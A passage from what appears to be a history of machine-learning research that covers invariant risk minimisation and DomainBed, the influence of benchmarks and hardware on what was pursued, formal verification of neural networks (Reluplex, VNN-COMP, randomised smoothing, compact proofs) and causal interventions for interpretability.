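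Causal research remained marginal within machine learning but continued in other fields. Epidemiologists and social scientists adopted Pearl's diagrams, and economists had long used structural equations. At the main American statistics conference, the number of papers with "cause" or "causal" in the title rose from 13 in 2003 to more than 100 in 2014.

Pearl dismissed most machine learning as "curve fitting" in a 2018 interview. *ML beyond Curve Fitting* (2018), a machine-learning researcher's introduction to Pearl's methods, calls this an overstatement that ignores reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning program acts and observes the consequences, so its data include interventions. Other machine-learning researchers came to share Pearl's interest in causality. In *From statistical to causal learning* (2022), Schölkopf and von Kügelgen argue that some of the field's hard open problems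 are intrinsically about causality.

### A method for surviving a change of environment

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted neural networks to benefit from causal structure without a hand-drawn causal diagram, which would make little sense for the pixels of an image. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), uses training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries, and keeps the data from each environment separate.

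The disease example shows why this might work. Suppose the variances that were 10 at the first hospital are 20 at a second. In the best formula that uses both measurements, the weight on the symptom changes from 0.91 to 0.95. In the formula based on exposure alone, the weight on exposure is exactly 1 at both hospitals. A relationship that stays the same across environments is a better candidate for a causal one.

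IRM looks for a way of processing the input that makes the same final prediction rule best in every environment. In its practical form, training minimises

Σ (error in environment e + λ × penalty in environment e)

The penalty measures how much the error would change if all the network's outputs were multiplied by a number slightly above or below 1. If the penalty is zero in every environment, such a small rescaling would not reduce the error in any of them. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

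To test the method, the researchers created Coloured MNIST. A network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so perfect digit recognition would score 75%. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
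|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training produced a network that relied on colour and did far worse than guessing when the pattern reversed. IRM performed nearly as well as the network that never saw colour. However, the proof that IRM finds stable relationships covers only linear models, and it requires enough sufficiently varied environments. The researchers tried to extend the proof to nonlinear models, which include neural networks, but could not.

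### The DomainBed comparison

A year later, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two members of the same team, ran a much broader test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, which compared ordinary training with IRM and seven other methods designed to cope with new environments. It used seven image collections, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each environment was held out in turn for testing.

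Every method has settings that researchers must choose, such as λ in IRM. In earlier papers, researchers often did not explain how they chose these settings, so they might have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method 20 random combinations of settings and compared three ways of picking the best one. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks.

| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured MNIST: ordinary | Coloured MNIST: IRM | Average of all seven: ordinary | Average of all seven: IRM |
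|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way they chose the settings. Ordinary training also outperformed earlier published results on four of the collections, probably because the pair used a larger network, tuned it carefully and varied the training images.

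IRM had a clear advantage only on Coloured MNIST, and only when the researchers used test data to choose its settings, which they do not consider a valid way to compare methods. On the other six datasets, it was about 1.8 points behind ordinary training even when its settings were chosen this way.

This is partly because held-out examples from the training environments contain the same misleading colours as the training data, so choosing the most accurate network favours one that relies on colour. Holding out a whole environment does not help either, because Coloured MNIST has only three. With one reserved for the test and another for choosing settings, IRM has only one left to train on, and it needs at least two to compare.

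### What the comparison refuted

DomainBed is strong evidence against IRM as a practical method, because people who had helped invent IRM gave it a fair chance and it did not beat ordinary training on realistic images. Theoretical work also raised doubts. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) argues that with nonlinear models the method can fail badly unless the test data are similar to the training data, though IRM was meant to work when they differ. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) finds that its practical form can miss the right relationship even in very simple problems. Researchers have kept developing the idea, for example in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), which seeks guarantees beyond linear models.

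The benchmark is weaker evidence against the general idea of seeking stable relationships. In six of the seven collections, the environment changes how the pictures look but probably not how a picture relates to its correct label. Only Coloured MNIST was built around the misleading correlation that IRM is supposed to remove. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question why a network trained on photographs should recognise cartoons, when anyone who needed that could collect some cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more useful test. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that the published code did not recreate the settings behind the published results.

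Ordinary training also had some help from human knowledge about causes. On all the collections except the two based on MNIST, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly cropped and flipped the training images and changed their colours. This teaches a network to ignore position and colour, which a person has decided do not determine what an object is. They describe such changes as a way of removing features, which helps if the changes happen to cancel the misleading correlations. On Coloured MNIST, removing colour would have solved the problem immediately, so they did not allow it.

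In the disease example, where we know the equations, causal knowledge does help predictions stay accurate when conditions change. Whether it helps more widely is still an open question, because nobody had shown by 2020 that a program could reliably find the equivalent knowledge in raw images. Every method for coping with new environments assumes that something stays the same, and the training data cannot confirm that it will.

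Causal models appeal to overseers mainly because their assumptions are explicit. A doctor who has never seen the hospital's data can object that a diagram leaves out the surgeon's experience. Data can sometimes expose a mistake too, because a diagram often implies that certain variables are unrelated. The method's hardest requirements, measuring every relevant variable and being free to experiment, are much easier to meet inside a neural network than in a hospital. After 2020, researchers increasingly studied networks by intervening on them.

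## How benchmarks and hardware decided what was pursued, 1986–2022

From the late 1980s, AI researchers used shared tests, such as the later DomainBed, to settle disagreements. With these tests, they could quickly see which method was most accurate. The tests and the computers they had also influenced what they worked on next.

### Shared data, a hidden test and one score

In the common-task method, an organiser gives every team the same training examples, holds back a test set, and scores all the results by one fixed rule. American speech researchers adopted it because funders had lost faith in them. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and speech research received little American funding for most of the next 16 years. DARPA resumed funding in the mid-1980s under Charles Wayne, a programme manager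 who insisted on measurable results. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

*Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) sets out the rules for one of DARPA's early tests. The National Bureau of Standards, the US measurement agency, picked 300 recorded sentences that no earlier test had used, read by 12 people. Teams whose programs were meant to understand any speaker trained them on recordings of 72 other people. The teams also needed a common word list, because one program wrote "San Diego" as two words and the official transcripts had it as one.

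A scoring program lined up each transcript with the correct one and counted the mistakes. Suppose someone says "show all ships near Hawaii" and the recogniser writes "show ships near the highway". It has missed "all", added "the" and replaced "Hawaii" with "highway". Three errors for five spoken words is an error rate of 60%.

Even this simple score could mislead, because the scoring program tended to count a missing word and an extra word as a single wrong word. The bias was tiny for good recognisers, but in a simulation of a very poor one, the program reported 0.16% of words missing when the true figure was 26.9%.

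### From speech to photographs

DARPA's first contest, in 1987, compared a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University with a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a series of unseen states, such as parts of words, and learns from recordings how likely each state is to produce each sound. Koch and Peterson report in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) that BBN's model won narrowly in 1987 and decisively a year later, when five more teams took part.

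The narrow win proves little because, by Pallett's account, the two teams used different recordings in the main part of the first test. BBN's program had been trained on the voices of its four speakers, while Carnegie Mellon's was tested on ten unfamiliar ones. By June 1988 all the teams were using the same sentences, so the later result is better evidence that statistical methods had overtaken hand-written rules.

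Such contests spread to other fields, including document search and computer vision, but for two decades no single method won them all. Several kinds of learning program were about equally accurate, so researchers also considered other merits, such as whether people could read what a program had learned. Many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that needed little data got credit for it.

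This changed with ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. Its design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a 1989 network, but it had 60 million parameters where LeNet had about 10,000. Other kinds of program could not use extra data and computing power as well. Tables of accuracy largely replaced the older plots, and the safest way to get a paper published was to make a small improvement to the leading neural network.

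### How far research narrowed

Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", a field organised around one method and one measure of success. They divide the field's history into three periods. Until 1987, the government funded leading symbolic researchers with few conditions, and rival schools had no agreed way to settle their differences. Benchmarks then provided a shared way to compare methods, but no single method won. From 2012 to 2021, neural networks dominated, and large technology companies replaced the government as the main influence on research.

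The evidence comes from 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the numbers on other learning methods stayed flat. Because the field was growing fast, those methods' share of papers shrank, but the flat numbers suggest that newcomers chose other topics, not that existing researchers left. The 14 venues include no specialist conference on planning or program verification, so the count is weak evidence about those lines of research.

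A follow-up preprint, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, argues that benchmarks and neural networks strengthened each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which favored large networks. Because those networks were hard to understand, research became harder to judge by anything except benchmarks.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured variety more directly. They identified the AI papers among 1.84 million articles on the preprint site arXiv and used a program to sort their contents into several hundred topics. One of their measures adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher sum means that research is more concentrated. Four equal topics give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the sum rises to 0.52.

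Variety increased strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, both by this measure and by another that also considers how different the topics are. This is only weak evidence that research narrowed, although the share of topics associated with symbolic methods did fall.

Papers involving companies were less varied than the rest on every measure. But when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organisations, only 5 of their 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other institutions clearly differed from zero. MIT and Stanford were among the narrowest institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft, so company money explains at most part of the narrowness.

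Benchmarks also do not explain some of the declines. The market for expert systems was already collapsing when DARPA held its first speech recognition contests, and no benchmark ever compared program verification with neural networks. Benchmarks better explain why so few newcomers took up these subjects later.

### Sutton's argument and the replies

Perhaps researchers concentrated on one approach because it was the best. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods that can use increasing computation are the most effective in the long run, "and by a large margin". Researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, which makes built-in human knowledge look like the best way to improve a program. That knowledge helps at first, but computing becomes much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, and simpler methods that can use the additional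 computation overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge.

Sutton's examples include chess, where a program relying on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where the same thing happened about 20 years later. He also cites image recognition and a DARPA speech contest, which he dates to the 1970s. Sutton grants that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but argues that in practice they compete for researchers' time, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation less useful.

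*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) accepts this account for semantic parsing, but blames the labour of writing grammars by hand rather than the logical forms. Sutton's argument is also less damaging to other symbolic methods than it may seem, because planners and automatic solvers depend on search, which he names alongside learning as a method that keeps improving with computation. People write only the description of the problem by hand.

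The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. Image-recognition networks worked well partly because their designers had built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also chose the networks' structure and labelled the training images. Brooks wanted comparisons to count everything a method uses, including human effort and electricity, and doubted that such expensive training was a sustainable way to make progress.

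Training the largest models has become too expensive for universities, as Brooks feared, but progress has continued through seven more years of scaling. Brown University (2026) agrees that Sutton's lesson has held in computer vision, though it suggests a possible exception for three-dimensional data, where some models have learned from fewer than a million examples.

Another reply bears more directly on oversight. In *The Wrong Classroom*, Bailey (2019) questions whether researchers who learn from benchmarks are always learning the right thing. In a passage quoted in *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, from the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Bailey accepts that the score matches the real goal in speech recognition and computer vision. The two may not match when the goal is as vague as "solving intelligence". Sutton's examples all compare performance, and none tests whether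 people can check or correct the winning program.

### Ideas that suited the machines

An idea can also win because it suits the computers and programming languages of its day. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives neural networks as the main example. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but standard processors ran them badly. A layer with thousands of nodes requires a huge number of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time. Standard processors did them more or less in sequence and lost time moving numbers to and from memory. Graphics chips, developed for video games and films, can do thousands at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

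Symbolic AI had earlier benefited from the available languages and hardware. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used LISP or Prolog, which are well suited to logical rules, and in the 1980s engineers designed several specialised computers for such programs. Expert systems failed commercially despite these advantages, so hardware explains their decline less well than it explains why neural networks took so long to succeed. Hardware can't explain IRM's poor results in DomainBed, because IRM trains ordinary neural networks on the same chips as competing methods.

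Unusual ideas may have faced a greater disadvantage since 2012, because chip makers now design for the calculations that neural networks already use. A new chip takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million to develop, according to Hooker. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better, ran reasonably well on standard processors but very slowly on the specialised chips. Hooker admits it is hard to know whether a particular idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

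### What rankings can settle

Benchmarks settled disputes that argument had not. John McCarthy thought intelligence rested on logical reasoning, while Marvin Minsky thought it emerged from many limited modules working together. Koch and Peterson describe how such disagreements hardened into separate schools, which promoted their ideas with toy problems such as stacking blocks. Success on these seldom carried over to harder problems. By contrast, a team that competed on new recordings could see when its favourite theory had lost.

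Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts the main criticisms of benchmarks but points out that their rankings have been surprisingly reliable. A model's accuracy often changes on new data, but the order of the models tends to stay the same. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, largely matched those on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy collection of web images as unlike ImageNet as they could make it, trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, and found the same ranking. This is good evidence that ImageNet identified real improvements in image recognition, though the models might rank differently on measures other than accuracy.

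Hardt thinks rankings of language models are less trustworthy because nobody outside the developer knows how much material resembling the test a model has already seen. A worse model may rank higher because it was better prepared. Testers can reduce this problem by training every model on the same practice material before testing.

Another problem with combining many tasks into one ranking is that adding a weak model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose models A and B take five tests, and A wins three of them. Their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6, so A leads. If a third model, C, comes last on the three tests A won and finishes between B and A on the other two, A's average rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

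### What a single measure may miss

In biology, exaptation means that a trait which evolved for one purpose later serves another, as when bones in the jaws of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that research ideas can also find new uses, but only if someone keeps them alive. They call the loss of such ideas under benchmark competition an "exaptation tax". One of their examples is the LSTM, a neural network for sequences published in 1997, which attracted little attention while other methods led the benchmarks and later powered voice assistants.

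The paper argues that the danger is greater now that researchers want AI to be aligned, interpretable and safe. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is judging, but people have to decide what "aligned" means, and they disagree. A benchmark might make the first popular definition standard before anyone has found a good one. The paper proposes judging submissions by several separate standards, choosing partly at random among papers of similar quality, and protecting venues for work that can't yet be compared by a score.

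Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can measure the value of discoveries that never happened, and they compare their case to protecting species whose future importance is unknown. All their examples eventually succeeded, so they show that good ideas can be delayed, not that any were permanently lost. The argument justifies keeping some variety but gives funders little help in choosing which lines to support. Their contrast is also too sharp for some safety questions. For example, people must decide that a drug pump should never deliver more than 80 mg, but once they have, there is a definite answer to whether its program obeys the limit.

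### Leaving a line without refuting it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. Pursuing a theory can be sensible even when a rival currently solves more problems, if the theory is improving faster.

Suppose one method scores 80% and gains a point a year, while another scores 60% and gains five. Someone who needs a working program today should use the first, but a student starting a career might reasonably choose the second. Researchers made a choice much like the student's when they took up neural semantic parsers while an older parser still had the top score on GeoQuery.

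By the same reasoning, a low score can justify leaving a line of research without refuting it. A researcher who abandoned planning in 2013 only had to believe that neural networks offered more progress per year of work. That judgement depended on the available data, the price of computing and the researcher's goals, all of which can change.

The table applies this distinction to the five research lines as the record stood around 2020.

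| Research line | What it promised | How people tested it | Why it lost attention | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Written rules can match a specialist's advice, and people can write enough of them, even for common sense | A blind comparison of MYCIN with specialists; four decades of work on Cyc | Rules cost too much to write and maintain, and systems failed outside narrow subjects | Expert-level advice: supported. Writing enough rules for common sense: close to refuted |
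| Program verification | A proof can guarantee that code meets its specification, under stated assumptions | Random tests of CompCert; attacks on vehicles running seL4 | Proofs and specifications took too much work for most software | Sidelined; the central claim held up |
| Planning | One general program can solve many kinds of problem, given a world model and a goal | International competitions since 1998 | Someone had to write the world model, and images and ordinary text came without one | Sidelined; planners kept improving at their own task |
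| Semantic parsing | A program can translate sentences into logic that a computer can execute | Shared benchmarks such as GeoQuery and Overnight | Grammars could not cover open language, and scores gave no credit for a readable query | Hand-written grammars for unrestricted English: close to refuted. Logical forms: sidelined |
| Causal modelling | Data and explicit assumptions can predict the effects of actions; later, neural networks can learn stable relationships | Mathematical proof for the first claim; DomainBed for IRM | Shuffled test data rewarded correlations, and causal assumptions were hard to check | Causal inference: sidelined in machine learning, widely used elsewhere. IRM as a practical method for images: failed its main test |

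## Proving properties of neural networks, 2017–2026

Program verification was too expensive for most software, but researchers have since tried it on neural networks. A trained network is also a program, so people can prove things about it without knowing what any weight is for. They usually try to prove that every input in a region produces an output in a safe set. For an image classifier, the region might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most 1/255 of full brightness at each pixel. The safe set would be all outputs that rank "stop sign" first.

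### Bounds for a two-neuron network

The network y = relu(x) + relu(−x), where relu(z) means max(0, z), outputs the absolute value of x, so y is never more than 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. A program that verifies networks (a verifier) must prove this bound without testing every value of x, because there are infinitely many.

The quickest method is interval arithmetic. Each relu lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it ignores that the two neurons share the same x and cannot both output 1.

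Linear relaxation keeps track of x by enclosing each relu between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which meets it at both ends. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, which proves the claim. In a larger network, the verifier carries bounds like these from one layer to the next, a method called bound propagation.

The lines are still approximations. At x = 0 each has a height of ½, so together they allow y to be 1 when it is really 0. In a deep network such gaps build up until the final bound is useless. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x; if x is at most 0, the first outputs 0 and y = −x. Even interval arithmetic gives the right bound of 1 in both cases. Branch-and-bound repeats this process, splitting only the cases that the current bounds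 leave unsettled. With n neurons that could each be on or off, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, therefore put off splitting the problem into cases for as long as possible.

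They demonstrate it on the same two-neuron network, asking whether an x between 0 and 1 can produce a y between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises y to 0.5. The first neuron then has to output 0.5, but its input is still 0, which violates the definition of relu. Reluplex raises the neuron's input to 0.5 and then x to match. All the values are now consistent, so Reluplex has found an answer, x = 0.5, without splitting. It splits on a neuron only after several such repairs to that neuron have failed.

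The main test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers were considering replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 neurons and used the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds to score five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and weak and strong turns to either side. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still fail somewhere between the tested cases.

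Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of situation where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The proofs for one of these took about three and a half hours for all 42 networks. Proving a different property took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four.

It also found that 35 networks broke a rule that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The networks tended to repeat their previous advice, even when that was to turn. People later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the rule had been too strict.

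### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 verifiers, and the main track had 3,373 questions. Three verifiers settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu within the limit of 116 seconds per question (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of them. It combines bound propagation on graphics chips with branch-and-bound, and it settled 94% of the main track. The table shows its results on six benchmarks.

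| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
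| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its questions allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, but they use the attention mechanism found in language models, which is harder to bound than ReLU. The benchmark's designers had cut these transformers to two or three layers. They had also removed the questions that a simple method could prove, so verifiers score lower than they would on a random selection. Even VGG-16 is thousands of times smaller than the largest current models.

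Training a network with verification in mind can make proofs easier, but it lowers the network's accuracy. One such network, trained on CIFAR-10, classifies 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the test pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2/255. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 classifies 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

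Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, far more than the winner. That could be a real advance, but the competition can't confirm it, because the organisers reject a reported proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed the questions for which they could find a counterexample.

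A proof checker would settle such cases, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, describes such a checker. Even a correct proof may not apply to the network as it runs, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) therefore tests whether ordinary software verifiers can handle the network's actual code, using a benchmark of 912 pieces of code.

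### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee without examining the inside of the network. It builds a new classifier that runs the original network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network answers "stop sign" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The new classifier will then keep answering "stop sign" after any change to the picture smaller than

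r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. A share p of the bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p), measured in standard deviations from the middle. If σ is 0.25 and p is 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2 and r is about 0.5.

The formula covers the worst case, in which a straight boundary separates "stop sign" from the other answers. If 97.7% of the noisy copies fall on the "stop sign" side, the boundary is two standard deviations of the noise away. The picture has to move that far before the share drops to half.

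This guarantee applies to the new classifier, not the original network. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because we can only estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all produce the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.3%. But the method works on networks far too large for branch-and-bound, since it only has to run them. The network must still recognise noisy pictures, and each answer takes many runs.

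### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

All these robustness guarantees hold only near particular inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues instead proved how accurate small networks are over all possible inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

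The obvious proof runs a network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs, which takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out how the networks do the task. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one less than it, almost regardless of their order, then copies what it attends to.

A proof can use this explanation to skip most inputs. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), allows for the worst possible order, and uses the results to bound the model's behavior on all other sequences. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input, but guarantees an average accuracy of only 95.3%. A proof that relied more heavily on the explanation took 16 times fewer operations than that and guaranteed 70.2%.

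Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network. They also found signs that when a proof is shortened by the same amount, a more faithful explanation loses less accuracy. Their explanations were always incomplete, and a proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of whatever is left out. If ten unexplained parts can each shift a result by 0.1 in either direction, the shifts would partly cancel in practice, but the proof has to allow for a total shift of 1. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors from unexplained parts as a key challenge for the method, and it would probably be much worse in a network with many layers.

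The method can also test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes a network and a proposed explanation of it, and returns a guaranteed level of performance. A vague or wrong explanation gives a weak guarantee or a long proof, so researchers don't have to rely on whether an explanation sounds convincing.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies an actual language model, though an old one, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Its method tries to certify that the model's predicted next piece of text stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly. For one size of change, the method certified 54% of 50 samples, but tests showed that some of the certificates were wrong. Widening the safety margin removed every error the tests could find but lowered the certified share to 40%. A margin chosen by testing gives good evidence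 that the certificates hold, but not a proof.

### Computation and meaning

Two separate obstacles prevent these methods from proving that a leading AI model is safe. The computation required grows with the size of the network, the size of the input region and the number of cases the proof must split into. Also, nobody can define "honest" or "harmless" as a region of inputs and a set of safe outputs.

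The ACAS Xu networks avoided the second obstacle because their inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so "directly ahead" is easy to define. Honesty has no such definition. The sentence "All the tests passed" is honest if the tests passed and the model knows it, and dishonest if the model knows they failed. The words are the same in both cases, so a fixed list of safe outputs cannot separate them. Defining honesty by the model's internal activations would first require a reliable way to read from them what the model takes to be true.

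Even a much simpler property of language is hard to define. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP are meant to recognise, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The benchmark's designers generated variations of each sentence, used a language model to turn every variation into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing them all. The verifier must show that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

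Two verifiers settled all 1,080 of these questions, so computation was no longer an obstacle. But a box can leave out rewordings that nobody generated, so a proof might not cover every real rewording. A box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples might be harmless. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

Slides published by the Topos Institute (2025) separate proofs about a network from the step that connects its inputs to the real-world problem, and put only question marks beside that step. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) says the field's main priority has been efficient algorithms and tools. The 2026 competition introduced a more expressive specification language that can compare two networks or two runs of the same one, but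 it still describes only numerical inputs and outputs. Some researchers propose defining safety through a model of the world instead, but someone would have to write and check that model too.

Faster proof search could relieve the first obstacle. AI is already helping, as it is with proofs about ordinary software. In two months, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results from it. AI systems might also find the detailed explanations that shorter proofs need. Some questions will probably remain too hard to settle, because verification is NP-complete.

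Faster search would help much less with the second obstacle. It can help people see what their specification implies, as Reluplex did when it found 35 networks that violated a rule that turned out to be too strict. People still had to decide whether to change the networks or the rule.

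## Causal methods for examining neural networks and agents, 2021–2026

Gross and colleagues' shorter proofs depended on an explanation of how a network does its task. Researchers can also test such explanations by experiment. Since 2021, many have treated a network as a structural causal model, in which earlier activations cause later ones, and intervened on it to run these tests.

Researchers can record every activation in a network and set any of them to any value. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that this avoids the problem of unmeasured causes. But a full causal diagram of a network is as unreadable as the network itself, so researchers look for a much smaller diagram that behaves the same way.

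### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. We suspect that it first computes S = a + b, stores S in a certain group of neurons, and then adds c. An interchange intervention tests this by copying activations from one run into another:

1. Run the network on a "source" input, (4, 5, 6), and record the group's activations. If we are right, they represent 4 + 5 = 9.
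2. Run the network on a "base" input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the group's activations with the recorded ones.
3. Compare the output with what the suspected algorithm would give. With S set to 9 and c still 3, the answer should be 12 instead of the usual 6.

This example, from Geiger and colleagues, also shows why one swap is not enough. If the group stored b + c instead, the network would compute 1 + 11, which is also 12. A different source input distinguishes the two possibilities.

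| What the group stores | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two give the same output after every matching intervention. Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs, so checking the variable S alone means testing a million pairs of inputs. For larger problems, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

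An older technique, probing, trains a small program to read a variable from a network's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses that information. In the last row of the table, for example, the group might hold a perfect copy of a + b that a probe would find, but the swap would show that this copy has no effect on the output.

### From sentence pairs to a language model

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The program that labelled the examples compares matching phrases first and then combines the results. A network based on BERT, a language model from 2018, got 88.5% of the test pairs right, while an LSTM got 46.3% despite scoring over 99% on its training examples. Interchange interventions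 showed that the BERT network, unlike the LSTM, partly followed the program's structure. This fits the idea that the structure explains the BERT network's better score, but the comparison covers only two networks.

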